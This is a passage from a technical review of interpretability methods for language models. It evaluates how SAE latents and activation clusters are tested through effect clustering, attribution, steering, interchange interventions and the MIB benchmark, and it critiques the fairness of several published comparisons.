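The first row of the table matters because a latent often has different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using an ordinary ReLU SAE, a top-k SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts, computed the logit changes as above (without subtracting the average), and classified the pattern of the changes. They did not compare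 different latents or group them.

The simplest pattern is a single direction, where removing the latent has much the same effect everywhere. Other patterns include a line along which the effect sometimes reverses, several distinct directions, and a subspace of a few dimensions.

One set of latents came from a search for latents that control which country the model associates with a city. Of these, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 had effects with a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure. Most of the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds, but latents with a single consistent direction would probably still be rare if the thresholds were moderately looser.

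The other latents were active in at least 90% of examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern or applying an invented rule. Counting each latent once per task and SAE gave 239 cases. Of these, three had a single direction, three had a low-dimensional structure, 74 were diffuse, and 159 could not be classified.

We should expect this of a latent that helps with copying. It supports "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects on the logits point in different directions even though it helps with copying in both. The latents also mattered to the tasks. Hoang and colleagues removed nine of the top-k SAE's latents together in a task that requires finding the label assigned to certain words, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed nine latents with similar activity, accuracy averaged 93.6%.

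Low cosines therefore don't refute a cluster that supposedly represents an operation. For such a cluster, the analyst can record how removing each member changes the logit of the correct answer in each context. Two copying latents then agree if removing either one lowers the logit of "apple" where "apple" is correct and of "car" where "car" is correct. For a cluster that supposedly represents a topic or a fact, the analyst can compare all members in the same contexts, so that variation between contexts isn't mistaken for disagreement between members.

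### Clustering by meaning and attribution together

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) included effects in the clustering instead of checking them afterwards. They clustered a model's different answers to the same question and asked whether answers with similar meanings also depend on the same internal features.

The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from its input. For each answer, the researchers computed two descriptions:

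- The semantic view is a vector from a separate text-embedding model, averaged over the tokens of the answer.
- The attribution view estimates how much each feature in the question contributed to the answer. For feature j with strength hⱼ, and an answer of T tokens with logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_T, it is

$$a_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_t}{\partial h_j}$$

The tilde means the average logit over the vocabulary has been subtracted. The derivative is how fast the logit changes as the feature gets stronger, so multiplying it by the feature's strength estimates how much the feature contributes to the logit.

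The clustering minimises an objective from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much detail a compressed description must lose:

$$\mathcal{L}=H(C)+\beta\big[\gamma D^{(e)}+(1-\gamma)D^{(a)}\big]$$

H(C) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises with the number of clusters. D⁽ᵉ⁾ is the semantic distortion, the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and its cluster's mean. D⁽ᵃ⁾ is the attribution distortion, which adds up absolute differences from the cluster's median in each coordinate. All three give more weight to more likely answers. A larger β produces more clusters, and a larger γ gives more weight to meaning.

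The algorithm starts with one cluster, alternates between assigning answers and updating centres, and splits or removes a cluster whenever that lowers the objective. For example, splitting a cluster with 40% of the probability into equal halves adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28, to the entropy. The split lowers the objective only if β times the mixed distortion (the expression in square brackets) falls by more than that.

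The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 300 questions from AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The researchers sampled 500 different answers to each, of up to 20 tokens. They compared their clusters with k-means on either view alone, choosing the number of k-means clusters to match the entropy. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the averages were:

| Clusters made from | Entropy | Semantic distortion | Attribution distortion |
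|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning alone | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.1 |
| Attribution alone | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.5 |
| Both | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.2 |

The two k-means rows show most clearly that members of a cluster can have similar meanings but different mechanisms, or the reverse. At the same entropy, clusters based on meaning had roughly 40% more attribution distortion than clusters based on attribution, while those based on attribution had roughly 40% more semantic distortion than those based on meaning.

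When a model was asked who sang "If God Was One of Us", the joint method, with γ = 0.5 and a low β, divided the answers into three clusters by style. One cluster named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, another named a group and described it at length, and the third used little formatting. The artists varied widely within each cluster because the model was making up names. At a higher β, the cluster that named groups split into answers that listed the members and answers that described the genre. Someone clustering by meaning would probably have expected a cluster for each artist.

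### What the joint method's scores show

Cho and colleagues report that joint clustering had the lowest mixed distortion in 94% of settings. But this score almost entirely measures attribution, because the two distortions it combines are on very different scales. At γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the joint method's mixed distortion was 4.66, of which meaning contributed only 0.09.

The attribution scores also don't compare the methods fairly. K-means had three times the joint method's attribution distortion, despite clustering on attribution alone. At another setting (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9), the joint method put nearly all the answers to each question into a single cluster, with an entropy of 0.00, and its attribution distortion was 18.9. K-means on attribution never got below 24.7 in the published table, even with several clusters. One cluster can't fit the data better than several well-placed ones by the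 same measure, so much of the gap must come from how the methods place their centres. K-means uses means, while the joint method uses medians, which minimise the absolute differences that the score adds up. Recomputing every method's centres as medians before scoring would make the comparison fair.

The steering test is more informative. For each cluster, the researchers chose a medoid, the answer closest to the cluster's centre, and took the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions to it. They then strengthened or weakened these features by varying amounts and measured how the logits of other answers in the cluster changed. If the features matter to the whole cluster, strengthening them should raise those logits.

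On the ambiguous questions, the rank correlation between steering strength and logit change was 0.20 to 0.35 for joint clusters, depending on the setting, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. So the features behind a typical answer in a meaning-based cluster had almost no consistent effect on the other answers in that cluster, which is direct evidence that answers can have similar meanings without sharing a mechanism.

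The researchers also steered with the features of a random member of each joint cluster, which gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.22. The members of a joint cluster therefore share some of their mechanism, but a random member represents it less well than the medoid.

The steering test did not include clusters based on attribution alone, so it can't show whether adding meaning helped. Results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, varied by model. For Qwen3-4B, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.52, but a random member did as well as the medoid. For Qwen3-8B, the correlations were close to zero for all the methods. On the ambiguous questions with Gemma3-4B, k-means on attribution alone matched or beat the joint method on mixed distortion at several settings.

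### Where linear attribution can mislead

The Qwen3-8B result on MMLU also shows that attributions can predict the wrong effect. At full suppression, the researchers set features with positive attributions to zero and doubled those with negative ones. Both changes should lower the logits of the cluster's answers. The researchers' measure of these logits fell by 0.9 to 2.2 on average on the ambiguous questions, but on MMLU it rose by 4.0 to 5.1 in all nine settings.

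An attribution extrapolates from the slope at the feature's current strength. This is exact only if the logit is a linear function of that strength. Suppose an output depends on two features, a and b, each with a strength of 1. Three simple formulas for the output give these results:

| Output | Attribution of each feature | Drop after removing one | Drop after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
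| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second case, the attributions add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both features. In the third, either feature is enough to keep the output at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, although removing both would change the output. Clustering by attribution would make them look irrelevant, and so would removing them one at a time.

Averaging over an answer's tokens can also hide effects. If a feature raises the logit of one token by 1 and lowers that of the next by 1, its average attribution is zero. The average would also be zero if the feature lowered the first and raised the second, so the two answers would look identical. Attributions to the question also leave out the influence of text that the model has already generated, which is a bigger problem for longer answers. Cho and colleagues found that for Qwen3-4B, this text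 accounted for about 55% of the total attribution by the thirtieth token.

Attributions are still useful because one backward pass estimates the effects of thousands of features. Before clustering them, the analyst should remove a random sample of features and report how often the attribution had the right sign and how well it predicted the size of the change. The sample should include features with small attributions, or it will miss cases like min(1, a + b).

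### Latents that can substitute for one another

Something like the third case may occur with real latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three latents in an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Their decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.24, but each seemed to steer the model towards or away from similar content. The researchers steered with one latent, with all three, and with random directions, at a range of strengths. They call this combination a steering grid.

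Subtracting 500 times the unit direction of any one latent left practical instructions readable, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting all three directions at that strength sometimes produced text that kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 completions, four of them recipes.

The joint intervention is also larger, because three nearly perpendicular directions add up to a vector 1.91 times as long as one. The researchers therefore compared it with other interventions of about the same total size:

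| What they subtracted | Completions filled with codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy latent alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

With the other sets of three, between 8% and 54% of completions were repetitive or otherwise broken, compared with 4% for the original set. But they broke in a different way, so the type of damage caused by the original set seems specific to its three latents.

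Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents can substitute for one another, but that the model needs at least one of them to give text its content. Their comparison between suppressing all three latents and suppressing only one is weaker evidence than their other comparisons, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing one latent damaged 3 of 24 practical answers, and suppressing three with the same total force damaged 5 of 24. Vocabulary became less varied by the same amount in both conditions, so most of the joint effect in this model may come from the size of the intervention.

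"Necessary" may also be too strong, because the intervention subtracted a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the latents were active, instead of setting them to zero. The philosophy latent's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective text than on practical text. If its decoder vector has a length near 1, subtracting 500 removes far more than the latent contributed. Showing necessity would require setting all three latents to zero on the tokens where they fire.

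Still, the equal-effects test needs a joint removal alongside the individual ones. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects measures how far the members interact:

$$I=\Delta_{\text{all}}-\sum_i\Delta_i$$

The value of I is zero for A, B and C if their individual effects add up to +1.8. For min(1, a + b), removing either input alone has no effect and removing both has an effect of −1, so I is −1. With three latents, the analyst can test all seven combinations. A group of 30 has over a billion, but the analyst can start by removing each member alone, removing the whole group, and then restoring one member at a time. If restoring any single member reverses most of the effect of removing the group, the members can substitute for one another.

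### Effects that change with strength

The steering grid also shows that a latent can have a different kind of effect when the intervention is stronger. Without steering, Qwen produced a disclaimer such as "as an AI" in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Strongly suppressing the disclaimer latent reduced this to 3.1%. Amplifying it should have kept the rate high, but the rate fell to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000. At 500, many answers were instead in the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

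Of these 96 answers, 84 were also heavily repetitive, but a standard detector, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of them. Suppressing a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Moderate suppression lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied as in ordinary answers.

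Members compared at only one strength may appear to agree or disagree in ways that don't hold at other strengths. It is safer to compare them at several, including plain removal, and to check how varied the vocabulary is at each. Without the vocabulary check, two latents could appear to have the same effect just because both break the text.

### Choosing what to cluster

The analyst should choose what to cluster based on the claim. Clustering by activations or co-activation is enough for a claim about which texts belong together. For a claim about what the model does with a concept, the analyst can cluster latents by their effects, using the cosine between their logit changes as the similarity. The equal-effects test then has to use new contexts, because members of a cluster will have similar effects in the contexts used to form it by construction.

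Clusters based on effects are not necessarily higher-level. A latent for full stops in recipes and another for full stops in court rulings may both promote words that begin a sentence. They would have the same effect but little in common conceptually, like the song answers that had the same format but named different artists.

Combining meaning and effects guards against both kinds of mixture, provided neither view dominates. A simple way to balance them is to divide each distortion by its value when everything is in one cluster. In the experiment by Cho's group, those values were about 0.26 for semantic distortion and 18.9 for attribution distortion. On this scale, the joint clusters in the table above removed about 31% of the first and 51% of the second, so γ = 0.5 would give the two views comparable weight.

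When members have different effects, the analyst should usually split the cluster. In the interest rate example, the analyst would remove C and might give A and B the more precise label "reasons for rates to stay low". But members should have different effects if the cluster represents a variable with several values. Latents for Monday and Tuesday, for example, should have opposite effects on the logit for "Monday", and splitting them would break up the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. For such a cluster, the relevant test is an interchange intervention.

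## Checking that the model uses what the cluster represents

Interchange interventions are the strictest of four tests of whether a model uses what a cluster represents. From weakest to strongest, an analyst can:

1. move an activation to a cluster's centroid and check whether the output fits the cluster's label
2. add a direction that leads towards the cluster and check whether the output shifts towards the label
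3. replace an activation with the centroid of its own cluster and check what the model can still do
4. copy the cluster's contribution from one input into another and check whether the output changes as predicted

### Pushing the model towards a cluster

Moving an activation **x** towards a centroid **μ** means mixing the two:

$$\mathbf{x}'=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

At α = 1 the centroid replaces the activation completely, much as in the two patching examples on Qwen2.5.

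A fitting output after overwriting an activation with a centroid is weak evidence that the model uses what the cluster represents. The centroid is an average of real activations that were each leading to some continuation, and averaging keeps what they have in common. Almost any grouping of similar activations should therefore produce a typical continuation. For example, if 60% of the activations in the grief cluster come from the phrase "sorry for your", the centroid will probably make the model write "loss". An analyst could mistake this for evidence of a concept of grief when the centroid represents little more than a stock phrase.

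Adding a direction leaves the original activation in place. With **x̄** as the overall mean and s as the size of the edit, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+s\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2}$$

A more demanding test checks whether the concept combines with other content. Adding a direction for grief to the model's activations as it writes a report of a football match should produce a sad report about football. If the model starts writing about funerals instead, the direction probably represents funerals. Even a good result shows only that the model responds to the direction when someone adds it. The model may not use that direction when it reads about grief.

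### Five controls

Each of these controls replaces the cluster's centroid or direction with something else and repeats the test:

| Control | What it means if the control does as well |
|---|---|
| One random member of the cluster | The effect comes from copying a single context, and averaging adds nothing |
| The centroid of a neighbouring cluster | The effect is not specific to this cluster |
| The centroid of a random group of equal size | The grouping does not matter |
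| A random direction of matched length | The effect comes from disturbing the activation |
| Several SAE latents changed together | The SAE already contains what the cluster adds |

Random groups drawn from all activations are a weak control. The centroid of n random activations is only about 1/√n as far from the overall mean as a typical activation is. With 10,000 members, that is about 1%, so all the random centroids are nearly the same point. A stricter control shuffles members between clusters but swaps only activations of the same token, which preserves each cluster's mix of tokens. If the shuffled centroids work as well as the originals, the effect comes from that mix.

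Random directions can also be too easy a control to beat, because arbitrary directions often have little effect on a model. In the codebook experiments by Garg's group, removing an unrelated codebook vector did damage, but removing a random direction did not. A better control is the difference between two randomly chosen activations, scaled to the length of the edit.

The control with several latents matters most for the claim about clusters. The analyst can choose the latents that are much more active on the cluster's members than elsewhere, set each to its average strength on those members, and scale the total edit to the same length as the cluster edit. Using only one latent would compare a complex edit with a simple one.

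Methods need to be compared at equal edit sizes because the strength setting means something different in each one. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared methods by the normalised distance between the original and the edited activation. They pushed four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee and San Francisco, using 210 open-ended prompts. At equal distances, the logit lens, which describes activations in terms of the model's own output vocabulary, generally succeeded more often than SAEs. The edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. An analyst should therefore report both success and coherence at each edit size. For an edit towards a centroid, that size is α‖**μ** − **x**‖.

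### Replacing an activation with its own centroid

The tests so far push a model towards a cluster from outside. Replacing an activation with its own cluster's centroid asks whether the cluster's label is enough for the model to carry on as before. The analyst does this at one layer for all tokens, because otherwise the model can recover the missing information from other positions. The share of performance that survives is

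$$R=\frac{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{centroid}}}{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where L is the model's prediction loss with the overall mean, with the centroids, and with the original activations. If these losses are 7.5, 4.5 and 2.5, the centroids preserve 60% of what the activations contribute beyond their mean.

Clusters can have a high value of R without being high-level, because much of a model's performance depends on the current token, and clusters that each represent a single token could preserve a lot of it. A useful baseline replaces every activation with the average activation for its token. Clusters that preserve more of the performance than this baseline must carry information about the context.

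Testing particular abilities is more informative than measuring the total effect. A cluster of all nouns mixes singular and plural, so after the replacement the model should have trouble choosing between "is" and "are". If it also can no longer predict whether a noun should follow, the cluster has not preserved even the information in its label.

If replacing an activation with its cluster's centroid damages the model's output, the result is harder to interpret than if the output barely changes. Averaging cancels whatever differs between members, so the centroid can be unlike any activation the model normally computes, and this alone might cause the damage. The analyst can test for this by substituting a random member of the cluster instead. If the model uses only what the members share, its output should stay much the same.

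### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention needs a hypothesis about which outputs depend on the cluster and which don't. Suppose an analyst believes that clusters for grief and celebration represent the mood of a letter. The test takes four steps:

1. Choose a base letter about a funeral, addressed to Anna, and a source letter about a wedding, addressed to Peter.
2. After each letter, ask either how the writer feels or who will receive the letter.
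3. While the model processes the base letter and question, replace the centroid's contribution with the one from the source letter, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c(\text{source})}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{c(\text{base})}$$

4. Count a success if the writer now feels happy but the letter is still for Anna.

The question about the recipient makes this test much stricter than steering. Copying the whole activation may change both answers, and copying nothing changes neither, so either method can succeed on only half of the questions.

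Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark on this idea (the name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). Its main score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the answer that the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer after the swap}=\text{predicted answer}\big]$$

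D is the set of base and source inputs, excluding those the model gets wrong before any intervention. Two of the benchmark's tasks are relevant here.

RAVEL, which Rumbelow also used, tests edits to a single attribute, here a city's continent, country or language. If the base city is Paris, the source city is Tokyo and the swapped attribute is the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still associate it with French. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so an intervention that does nothing scores at least 50%, and more if many city pairs share the swapped attribute.

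MCQA uses multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. The variable of interest is the position of the correct option. Suppose the base question has options labelled A, B, C and D, and the last is correct. The source question has options labelled E, Z, F and L, and the second is correct. Copying only the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B. If it answered Z, that would mean the intervention had copied the letter, and if it answered D, that would mean the intervention had changed nothing.

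The MCQA score averages over three kinds of source question, which change the position, the letters, or both. When only the letters change, the position stays the same, so the correct prediction is the original answer. Doing nothing therefore scores about 33%.

### Learned masks and distributed alignment search

A dictionary doesn't show which of its parts correspond to a variable such as "continent". The benchmark finds them with desiderata-based masking (DBM), which learns a mask **m** over the features **f**:

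$$\mathbf{f}'=(1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{f}_{\text{base}}+\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{f}_{\text{source}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask entry of 1 copies a feature from the source, and an entry of 0 keeps the base's value. The mask entries start as continuous values so that gradient descent can adjust them, and training pushes them towards 0 or 1. The mask is trained to make the model give the predicted answers, so it depends on labelled examples even if the dictionary doesn't. The features can be SAE latents, principal components or the entries of the activation itself. "DBM" on its own refers to this last version.

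Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns the directions. It looks for a matrix **Q** of perpendicular directions such that swapping the subspace they span gives the predicted answers:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}+\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})$$

DAS shows roughly how well a linear method can do when it is trained to find a specific concept. It did best overall in the tests by Mueller and colleagues, while SAE latents were no better than the activation's own entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. This is a reason to try region-based methods, since assigning an activation to a region is also a nonlinear step.

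Even this test can mislead if the input pairs are badly chosen. In an addition task, the researchers used DAS to look for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that represents carrying a one. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent the carry on pairs that differed only in the carry, but it failed on random pairs. In the first set, the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry, so the subspace could have represented the tens digit instead. In the random pairs, the carry and the tens digit were independent. The letters in the example above would need to be chosen with similar care, because a wedding letter probably differs from a funeral letter in vocabulary and length as well as mood.

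### How MFA does on the benchmark

Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on both tasks by learning a mask over its parts. For each activation, the mask can copy which region the activation belongs to, its coordinates within the region, or both. The table gives the best layer for each method. The scores for swapping the whole activation come from Mueller and colleagues. The rest come from Shafran and colleagues, who took the results for methods other than MFA from the benchmark.

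| Task | Whole activation | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, Language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, Country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, Continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, Language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
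| Llama, Country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beats the SAEs by 4 to 15 points on all eight tasks and slightly outscores DAS on Continent. On its face, this is the best evidence that clusters capture variables that SAE latents miss.

On MCQA, however, a method can beat the SAEs without isolating anything. Copying the whole activation scores 77% on Gemma, 12 points above the SAE and only 3 below MFA. Both MFA and PCA score best at layer 17, where the last token's activation presumably holds the position of the answer and little that conflicts with it. SAEs are at a disadvantage at such a layer because the benchmark always keeps the base's reconstruction error, so they can't copy the whole activation. The validation set also has only 50 questions. A score of 80% on 50 independent questions has a standard error of nearly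 6 points, and although each question appears in several pairs, the 2-point gap between MFA and PCA is very weak evidence of a real difference.

Shafran's group also tested Gemma with the mask restricted to centroids. The RAVEL scores barely changed, at 86% for Continent, 64% for Language and 59% for Country, but the MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%, close to the score without any intervention. They conclude that the region captures a city's attributes, but that capturing an answer's position requires the directions within a region. This would make sense if regions hold broad properties and loadings hold the details.

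### What the two methods learned from

The comparison is uneven because only the MFAs were trained on benchmark data. Shafran and colleagues trained small new MFAs for this test instead of using their large general-purpose ones. They used the benchmark's training split, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best combination of settings on the validation split. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections from 2024, the year before the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues trained only the mask on benchmark data.

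An MFA trained only on prompts about cities can use all its regions to represent differences between those prompts, while an SAE for general text also has to cover things like recipes and source code. Using 25 or 50 regions may also favour broad attributes, since that is enough to give each continent its own regions but not each country. This would explain why MFA does so much better on Continent than on Country.

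PCA provides a partial check, because its components also came from benchmark data. On RAVEL it did about as well as the SAEs and clearly worse than MFA, so access to the benchmark's data can't fully explain MFA's advantage over the SAEs.

But clustering can't explain the RAVEL scores either, because a single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and one set of loadings for all activations, matched MFA's scores. It reached only 35% on MCQA, which the researchers take as evidence that harder tasks need separate regions. However, the single analyzer had only as many directions as one MFA region, so it may have had too few. PCA, which has no regions but many more components, scored 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama.

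The scores at individual layers raise a further doubt about RAVEL. After the last layer, an edit at the city's name can't affect an answer that comes later in the prompt. The source's last token needn't help either, because the source prompt may ask about another attribute or may just be a sentence that mentions the city. The other methods do get worse there, as one would expect, but MFA stays almost exactly at its best score:

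| Gemma, last layer | SAE | DBM | MFA | MFA's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 66.4 | 61.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| Language | 54.6 | 54.6 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Country | 50.6 | 50.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

The identical SAE and DBM scores for Language and Country are probably the scores an intervention would get if it changed nothing. MFA could get its scores with edits that also changed little, if changing nothing was more often correct on its test examples. That would also explain why a single factor analyzer and the centroids alone did equally well. MFA may instead have found something at the last layer that the other methods missed. Until someone settles the question by scoring the unedited model on the same examples, MFA's lead on RAVEL is uncertain.

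A fair comparison would train both methods on the same activations and would have two versions. The first would fit an SAE and an MFA with equal storage to the benchmark's training prompts. The second would use a general-purpose SAE and one of the large MFAs, and learn only the masks from the benchmark. The second version is closer to how an analyst would use either method, because in practice analysts don't know in advance which variables to look for.

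### Steering with centroids

The steering test did use the large MFAs. Shafran's group tested 250 random centroids or latents per method at each of two layers in Gemma and two in Llama, steering the models as they continued the prompt "I think that". For MFA, the group moved the activation towards a centroid, and for SAEs, it added a latent's decoder direction. It tried 15 strengths with eight continuations each, and a language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the concept's description. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two at the best strength.

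On Gemma, MFA's median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher on average, but MFA did poorly at layer 8. The gains came from closer matches to the concept, since MFA's continuations were slightly less fluent on average. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. In most settings, MFA also did better than the method of adding the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

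A prompt that named the concept still performed better, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. Both methods had the advantage of being given the concept in advance.

These results show that centroids are useful for steering, but moving an activation toward a centroid always removes part of the original activation, and at α = 0.5 it removes half. This does little harm when the prompt is "I think that", because there is hardly any content to preserve. AxBench, the source of the scoring rubric, normally includes a third score for whether the output still follows the instruction. Without that score, a centroid that erased the topic of the prompt would not be marked down.

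The researchers did check whether the type of edit explained the gap, using 100 centroids and 100 latents at layer 18 of Gemma:

| Mean final score (maximum 2) | Moving towards the vector | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| MFA with 32,000 regions | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| SAE | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Each method scored highest with the edit that the main test used for it. In this sample, MFA's advantage is only about 0.045, or one and a half standard errors. Both scores are low in absolute terms.

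The other two cells of the table aren't fair tests. Adding a whole centroid counts the shared offset twice, unless the analyst first subtracts the overall mean. Moving an activation towards an SAE direction removes part of that offset. A fairer test would move it towards the average of the activations on which a latent fires. If these averages steer as well as MFA centroids, the benefit comes from steering towards average activations, regardless of which method selects the activations to average.

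As in the comparison of interpretable shares, the centroids had new descriptions and the latents had existing ones. A poor description lowers the score even if the latent has a clear and consistent effect. Each method was also judged on its own concepts, so a method with easier concepts would score higher. A better test would pair each centroid with the latents closest to it in meaning, describe both with the same procedure, and judge both against the same target.

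The procedure favoured SAEs in one respect. The researchers tried both signs of every latent and kept the better one, so each latent had twice as many chances as a centroid to score well. MFA's practical advantage on Gemma is therefore probably real. But it doesn't show that the centroids represent higher-level concepts, because a centroid for a stock phrase can steer as reliably as one for an emotion.

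### Whether readable features steer better

An analyst could skip most of these tests if readable features also had predictable effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, with five types at six levels of sparsity on each of three models. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used AxBench's three scores on 100 latents per SAE, choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and measuring the result on another.

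The rankings of the SAEs by readability and by steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more readable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents. It was −0.22 for those with about 520, which isn't clearly different from zero with only 15 SAEs in each group. Averaging the correlation across settings can therefore hide large differences between them.

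Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the output. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j$$

where pⱼ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. Latents with a large change in either direction were candidates for steering. This selection improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier criterion. Among the selected latents, the correlation with readability fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. So readability may be useful for avoiding poor dictionaries, but it gives little help in choosing among latents that already have strong effects.

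The study didn't include clusters, and because it compared whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the more readable latents within one SAE steer better. An analyst could easily run the same analysis on a single model's clusters, ranking them by readability and by the size of their effect under one of the stronger tests. The analyst should choose the clusters at random or report every cluster tested, because the most readable ones may not be the ones the model uses.
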